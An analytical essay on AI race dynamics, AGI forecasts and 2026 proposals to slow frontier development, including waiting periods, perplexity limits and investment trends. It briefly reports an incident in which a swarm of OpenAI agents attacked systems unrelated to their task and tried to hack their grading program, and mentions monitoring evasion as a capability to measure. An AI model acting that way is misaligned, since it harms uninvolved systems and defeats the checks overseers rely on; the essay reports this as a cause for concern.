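In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition could make developers less careful. In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

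Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that reduces safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ / (en)

If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ = 1, calculated with the model's formulas.

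| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in every column of the table. The danger also rises when teams know about skill levels, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, as does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. However, when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

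The model contains no dates, so it can't show that a race makes AGI arrive sooner. A forecast could still make the race more dangerous by attracting more teams, or by convincing each team that a rival's victory would be a disaster. News about how close each company is to AGI could also do harm, even if nobody predicts a year. The model leaves out laws, customers and agreements between teams, any of which could make cutting corners less attractive.

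*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case for a national race to AGI. That case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Only the first assumption concerns timelines. In the version the paper criticizes, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. With these payoffs, a country should race whether or not its rival does.

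Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, for example through war or loss of control. Suppose this reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and of racing together from 2 to 1. Each country now does better by holding back if the other does, and should race only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one-third. These numbers are invented, but they show how talk of a race can lead a country to race by persuading it that its rival will. With the original numbers, the country would race anyway.

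### Talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an actual race to develop AI and talk of one could encourage developers to neglect safety or increase the chance of conflict. They accepted that such talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for researchers and China announcing ambitious goals, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation.

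The evidence that China's government is racing to AGI is weak. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. Its latest five-year plan does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing race as one between mostly American companies. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the supposed race with China isn't worth running.

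American warnings could still lead China to compete harder, which Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one anecdote, and Chinese officials had other reasons to want an AI industry that didn't depend on the United States.

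Companies have also used the race to oppose regulation at home. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes such arguments as calls for a "Regulation Sacrifice". They may have helped weaken or defeat some bills, but a law that only requires a company to publish its safety plans would hardly have delayed AGI. The effect on safety is probably larger than any effect on when AGI arrives.

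### Hype and the direction of cause

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued that developers keep investment coming by insisting that AGI is close. It said that warnings about extinction help developers by making AI seem more powerful than it is and attracting more interest. OpenAI's founders combined a promise and a warning in 2015, when they wrote that the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI were both hard to imagine.

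Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts money because its promise is vague. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but nobody can test a promise to transform civilization at an undefined time. This suggests that a dated forecast might be less useful to promoters, since people can check whether it came true. Belsunces Gonçalves bases the argument on theory and public statements and does not measure how much investment AGI claims caused.

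Money may also influence the forecasts. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that people in AI had financial and political reasons to claim that AGI was near. If so, rising investment could cause short forecasts to spread, so a correlation between the two would not show that forecasts attract money.

Critics of the essay replied that many researchers had the opposite incentive. These researchers remembered earlier collapses in AI funding and feared that hype would lead to another, so long timelines seemed more respectable. Other critics objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam. Six years later, one commenter conceded that the promoters of 2019, whatever their motives, had been right that most people underestimated AI. Biased forecasters can still be right, so their incentives are a reason to check their arguments but aren't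 enough to reject them.

### Limits on the loop

Money takes time to turn into computing power. OpenAI, for example, has signed contracts for far more capacity than its partners have built. If chips and electricity are scarce, some of the extra money only raises prices. If spending doubles and the price of computing rises by 25 percent, developers get 1.6 times as much compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, they gain about four months, instead of the six they would gain if prices stayed the same.

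This delay also weakens the loop as AGI gets closer. A very large data center takes about three years to build, so if a company starts one because of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, it will open too late to affect what happens in 2027. In so short a time, a forecast could speed up development mainly by leading companies to shorten safety tests or move existing chips from serving customers to research.

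A race and a large budget also don't speed up AI development if researchers don't know how to use the money. In the 1980s the US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute considers the program a failure even by its own goals. The comparison with today is limited, because developers now have a method that has improved with more computing power for years.

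A boom that ends badly could delay AGI. In the example of three years of fourfold compute growth instead of threefold, developers got nine months ahead. If investors then panic and compute doesn't grow for a year, developers end up almost three months behind where steady threefold growth would have put them. A crash could also discredit the idea that AGI is imminent, as *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* suggests. But the data centers would still exist, and surviving companies might buy them cheaply.

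Finally, customers would have paid for many of the data centers anyway. The more spending their demand explains, the closer m is to 1. But m is probably not exactly 1, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest customers and buy much of their computing to develop future models.

### Publishing forecasts

Someone who expects AGI soon has to weigh how much a public forecast would improve preparation against how much it would speed up development. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in 60 months, a forecast brings it two months closer, and safety researchers do a constant amount of useful work each month. Publishing is then worthwhile if it raises that monthly amount by at least 3.4 percent. This is a low threshold. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, for example, increased their safety work partly because of shorter timelines. The calculation is less favorable if the forecast also makes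 companies careless.

Whether a short forecast speeds up AI development depends partly on who learns something new from it. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AGI or something similar could be close, so another short forecast probably told them little. Officials, donors and students had more to learn, but nobody can choose who reads a published forecast. Almost a million people visited the AI Futures Project's website in the weeks after it published *AI 2027*, and members of the group gave a talk at OpenAI. The scenario includes a race between the United States and China that the group did not recommend, but a reader might still conclude that their country should win it.

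Keeping forecasts secret also has drawbacks. The people who in 2018 insisted on confidentiality when they discussed early AGI could not stop developers from learning how important AI was, and the public had less time to consider the danger. Secrecy also makes a forecast impossible to check, which was an issue in the argument over Jessica Taylor's essay. A commenter in that argument proposed, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and most of their reasons but withhold technical ideas that could help someone build AGI.

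Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, accepts in *Enough about AI timelines* that a careful forecast can be useful for reaching the public. But she thinks most small updates to timelines don't affect what anyone should do, and that people discuss them partly because it feels like a game. Her group would ask for a pause whether AGI was three years away or ten.

Forecasters can reduce the risk of encouraging a race by being careful about what they say besides the date. The arguments for racing depend heavily on the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, and a forecaster can give AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2029 without making that claim. Forecasters can also state the chance that AGI will take much longer, which gives companies and governments a reason not to stake everything on building it first.

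## 2026: proposals to slow AI development

The belief that AI would soon do most AI research had drawn money into the field for years. In 2026 it also led many of the people building AI to ask for ways to slow down. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case that happened.

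### The employees' letter

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter later had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that their companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", but gave no date. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown.

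They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. A limit on training, for example, would need some way for one country to check that another was keeping to it. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

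Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of how the government was already treating AI companies. That summer Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government could already hold back an American model, but it had no comparable power over foreign developers, and a company could still use a withheld model in its own research.

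### Amodei's call in September

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

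OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
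- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on chips.

He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought even one or two more years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

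Short timelines alone don't seem to have led Amodei to call for a slowdown. His timelines were already very short in February 2025, but he didn't ask the industry to slow down then. In September 2026, he cited faster progress he had seen inside the industry and an attack that had already happened, and used both to predict that worse would follow. The AI Futures Project's sharply shortened forecast can't have prompted his call, since it came out two months later.

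*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. The US and Chinese governments did not take up the proposal that weekend.

### A waiting period for new models

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

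The most direct proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Without the rule, a company could put a model to work on its successor within about a week of finishing training. The delay would give people time to test the model first, while research continued with older models. Amodei thought AI might be able to build its own successors without human help "in the near future", and called it dangerous for any company to let it do so.

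Anthropic adopted some of this voluntarily. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

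### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Their argument applies even to a perfectly aligned system, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

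The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive if the safeguards are hard to build, because a company might then have to stay at one limit for years. But Altman and Brockman don't specify what safeguards would be enough, and a company that judges its own safeguards has a reason to be lenient.

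The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Mechanism | What prompted it | Who would enforce it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Develop tools for a later slowdown | Companies may be close to automating AI research | Governments, by international agreement | No date |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies, shared limits, talks with China | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack | Companies first, then governments | Severe danger possible in 6 to 12 months |
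| OpenAI, November | Limits on how far AI exceeds people | The prospect of superintelligence that people can't control | Companies, by their own commitments | Depends on capability, not a date |
| Amodei, November | Waiting period, mandatory testing, power to block models | AI may soon build its successors unaided | A government agency | "Near future"; first wait of 60 to 90 days |

### Perplexity as a yardstick

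Limits on capability need a way to measure it. Earlier in November, Pachocki had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gave probability *p* to each token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Comparisons between companies are fair only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how the companies divide it into tokens.

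Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5, although they would help competitors judge the company's progress. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that no developer pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

A perplexity limit would avoid one weakness of the compute thresholds in existing laws, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much computing power it took to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who made a similar point but wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

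Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized the problems in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The first is that perplexity does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

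Companies could also cheat, at almost no cost, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pretraining to make models misaligned. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models train on) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

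Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already wanted to use other measurements alongside it. Kaplan suggested measuring a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last of these comes closest to what worried Amodei and the employees, but it is hard to measure from outside the companies, which hold most of the evidence.

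### Why a six-week delay gained two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

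The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one large training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, running smaller experiments and improving reinforcement learning. The run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

A six-week delay to a new model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the new model would let researchers work 6 percent faster than they do with the current one. In 42 days without it, they do 42 days of work instead of about 44.5, and once they have it, they can make up the difference in less than two and a half days. If the new model would make them 50 percent faster, the same delay would set research back two weeks. If the delayed model were itself the first dangerous one, the danger could arrive nearly six weeks later, unless another company got there first.

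Stopping all research would have a much larger effect and cost much more. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for the 12 months after September average about $8 billion every six weeks, so it has a strong financial reason to keep its computers in use.

Waiting periods slow development more, because they apply to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model as Lifland to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's medians for the AI Futures Project's two milestones.

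| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one, so the delays don't simply add up with each generation. The delays grow later, when faster progress puts a two-month-old model further behind.

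Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Even with Lifland's favorable assumptions, Gould and Bostock's four months are much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. These results come from one model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

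### What governments offered

Governments responded with declarations and plans for negotiation. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

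Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

On the same day that Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned in a speech that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, although in September a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law.

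Burnham's reason for urgency was much like the employees' and Amodei's, but diplomacy is slow. On Guterres's schedule, a UN framework would be ready in November 2027, and countries would still have to implement it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers during 2027.

The American government took smaller steps. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei cites, advocated measures similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits how fast a company can improve its models.

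### Regulatory capture and antitrust

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Audits and resident evaluators cost relatively little for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but might keep a smaller competitor out of the market. A limit on the pace of progress could also protect whichever companies are ahead when it takes effect.

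Some details of the plan fit this charge poorly. The waiting period would slow the leading developers most, since they train the most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself with federal regulation would normally ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits.

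On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers get less for their money, but each company may decide to do so independently. The case therefore depends largely on whether the leaders agreed to anything or only said similar things in public.

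Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

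### Competition with China

American companies could lose their lead if only they slowed down. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day waiting period delayed American companies by about four months and Chinese developers did not slow down, two to eight months of that lead would remain. An extra year or two of delay would eliminate it.

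Amodei proposes slowing China as well, mainly by restricting its access to chips, while seeking agreements where possible. He rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland also thinks the lead matters, but believes that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, so China would have to take part in a slowdown.

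### Too little, from the wrong people

Other critics doubt that companies in the race can be trusted to slow it. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example of responsible practice that competitors feel pressure to copy. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more sympathetic, pointing out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which was a real sacrifice.

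Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would total only 12 weeks.

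People who hold this view have put forward much stronger plans. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Members of MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI systems (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

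Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers any pause infeasible. Lifland still sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day experiment, because it would give companies practice with a method that governments could later require for much longer.

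## Separating beliefs from capability gains and commercial success

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, his AGI timeline was already short, AI was improving faster than before, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. Any of the three could have persuaded him. Most of what investors, governments, researchers and donors did after 2022 also has several possible causes, because better models changed people's beliefs and companies' revenue at the same time.

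### The problem and the counterfactual

A better AI model can attract customers, lead forecasters to expect AGI sooner and alarm a government, all within a month. These effects then influence one another. In July 2026 Wiblin gave unexpectedly fast revenue growth as one of five reasons for expecting AGI sooner, and Sarma and colleagues treat large technology companies' spending as an implicit forecast. If forecasters expect AGI sooner while spending rises, their beliefs may have caused the spending, the spending may have changed their beliefs, or better models may have caused both.

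Suppose that in one year AI revenue doubles, forecasters come to expect AGI two years sooner, and a company raises its spending by $60 billion. The company could be adding $60 billion for each doubling of revenue, regardless of forecasts, or $30 billion for each year taken off the expected date, regardless of revenue, since both rules fit the increase.

Suppose that revenue doubles again the next year but forecasts move two years later. A company that responds only to revenue would add another $60 billion, and one that responds only to forecasts would cut $60 billion. If the company actually adds $50 billion, a doubling of revenue raises its spending by $55 billion and each year that forecasts move earlier raises it by only $2.5 billion, provided nothing else changed and the company could adjust within the year. Years when revenue and forecasts move in opposite directions are therefore much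 more informative than years when they move together.

To separate the effect of beliefs, we have to ask what each group would have done with the same models and the same revenue if it had expected AGI to be decades away. People can see the same models and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of existing systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s, and skeptics, who think AGI needs new methods and may not arrive until the 2050s or later. They also describe "economic skeptics", who may expect AGI soon but think it will not transform the economy until the 2040s or later. An investor in data centers might care more about when the economy changes than when AGI arrives, because customers pay for the buildings.

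With a distant AGI date and everything else unchanged:

- Cloud companies would still build for paying customers, but would have no reason to prepare for superintelligence in 2028.
- Governments would still test whether models help people make weapons or hack computers, but would probably spend less on tests for loss of control.
- Legislators would still regulate harms from existing AI, and might wait before writing rules for models more capable than any yet built.
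- Alignment researchers would still experiment on existing models, but without four-year deadlines.
- Donors would still fund AI safety, with less reason to approve grants in days.
- 80,000 Hours would probably still rank AI highly while publishing new articles on other subjects.

### When forecasts moved later in 2025

Between February 2025 and January 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved about three and a half years later. Wiblin attributes this partly to disappointment that training models to reason about mathematics and code didn't make them much better at messier tasks such as booking a flight, and that much of their improvement seemed to come from using more computing time on each question, which makes every answer more expensive.

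Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than expected. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters with fairly short timelines predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion in annual revenue. The companies reached $30 billion, nearly five times their starting point. Models also kept improving. Progress in late 2025 on an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 benchmarks was at least as fast as it had ever been. So for a few months, people came to expect AGI later even though models were improving and revenue was growing.

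The table shows what each group did during that period.

| Area | What happened as forecasts moved later | Other reasons it may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about 70 percent more in 2026 than in 2025 | Signed contracts and growing revenue |
| Safety grants | Coefficient Giving more than doubled its yearly commitments | It was catching up after a slow start |
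| State laws | California and New York enacted laws on frontier models | Legislators had begun work on both bills earlier |
| EU law | The Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses, but not those for general-purpose models | Officials wanted simpler rules and more competitive companies |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours later changed its stated date but kept its strategy | AGI by 2035 would still come early in a young reader's career |
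| Alignment research | Google DeepMind's interpretability team sought quicker results | Current models had become more useful to study |

Only the European delay looks like a response to forecasts that AGI would arrive later, but it doesn't fit that explanation well. Officials who had come to think AGI was further away would have had the most reason to relax the rules for the most capable models, and the Commission left those rules unchanged.

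Fitzgerald records that in January 2026 Amazon expected to spend $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Using midpoints, the total was $505 billion, up from $295 billion in 2025. By July, after AGI forecasts had moved earlier again, the three companies' plans had risen to about $558 billion. About four-fifths of the planned increase was therefore in place by January, when the Metaculus median date for AGI was at its latest. Forecasts made after January can explain at most about a fifth of the increase, and probably less, because revenue was also growing extremely fast that spring.

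Contracts could still hide the effect of AGI expectations on spending. If a company has already committed three-quarters of next year's spending, and it cuts the rest by 20 percent because it now expects AGI later, its total falls by only 5 percent. Nobody outside the company would notice a cut that small if it had planned to spend 70 percent more than this year.

The period was also short. Wiblin notes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and wrote two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had made agents useful for substantial projects, and opinion in the industry changed within weeks. A company, donor or legislature that noticed forecasters predicting a later date for AGI could reasonably have waited a few months before changing a plan that had taken years to make. The test is therefore evidence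 against a quick response to public forecasts, but these groups could still have responded slowly to several years of forecasts that AGI would come soon.

### Whose beliefs count

The people who approve budgets may not share the views of Metaculus users. David Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, describes the same divergence but draws a different conclusion. Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, thought data center spending seemed to imply a probability of AGI increasingly different from the one scientists' reasoning supported. In his account, leading researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI while companies discussed building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of capacity. He concluded that the new investment must be mostly a bet on AGI, since nothing less could justify plans that large.

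If Cahn is right, the late-2025 test fails for data centers, because the builders' beliefs never changed. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said he still wanted Meta to be ready for the most optimistic date for superintelligence, which fits this account.

But Cahn's argument works only if ordinary revenue could not pay for the data centers. When he wrote, ChatGPT was earning just over $12 billion a year and Anthropic more than $5 billion. Anthropic alone then earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Wiblin estimates that $600 billion of AI investment needs about $600 billion of yearly revenue to earn a good return, because chips wear out or become obsolete. The industry earned far less than that in mid-2026, but he thinks it could reach that level without superintelligence if the trends continued for another couple of years. Cahn's argument is therefore stronger for the largest proposals,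 much of which has not been built, than for the data centers that companies have already paid for.

### Companies that saw the same models

Microsoft knew OpenAI's models as well as any outside company, yet in the second half of 2024 it gave up sites it had planned to lease. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over some of them. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, the analyst Dylan Patel said his firm, SemiAnalysis, had once expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 and now expected about 9.5.

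Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also expects slower economic change than many AI developers do. He noted in the interview that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to produce visible growth, and thought AI might do so in 20 or 25. Microsoft may have built less for reasons other than his longer timelines.

Nadella gave other reasons. He didn't want to depend on one customer, OpenAI, or to fill several gigawatts of capacity with one generation of chips when the next would need different power and cooling. He also wanted capacity in Europe, India and the Gulf, where local rules or customers required it. The pause began while public forecasts were moving earlier, and it didn't last. Microsoft expects to spend more than Meta in 2026. Nadella's long view may have influenced what Microsoft built more than how much it built. He said a company had to think about the next 50 years,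 and he preferred data centers that could serve many customers and many kinds of models.

It isn't clear that Nadella expects AGI to arrive late. The forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* infers that he does from his answer to a question about a single model that learns every job in the economy. Nadella accepted that such a model would be "game set match" for its competitors, but doubted that any one model would spread so widely. His doubt is about competition, and someone who expected several companies to build AGI could share it.

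Oracle made the opposite choice and built capacity for OpenAI on a huge scale. Dylan Patel expected Oracle's capacity to grow from a fifth of Microsoft's to more than Microsoft's by the end of 2027. Oracle's executives may have believed more strongly in AGI than Microsoft's did, but Oracle, as a small cloud company, also had more to gain from one enormous customer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what both companies' directors expected when they made their decisions.

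Anthropic is almost the reverse of Microsoft. In February, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) that he still expected extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic was buying somewhat less computing power than some of its competitors. He said that if Anthropic bought enough for yearly revenue of $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

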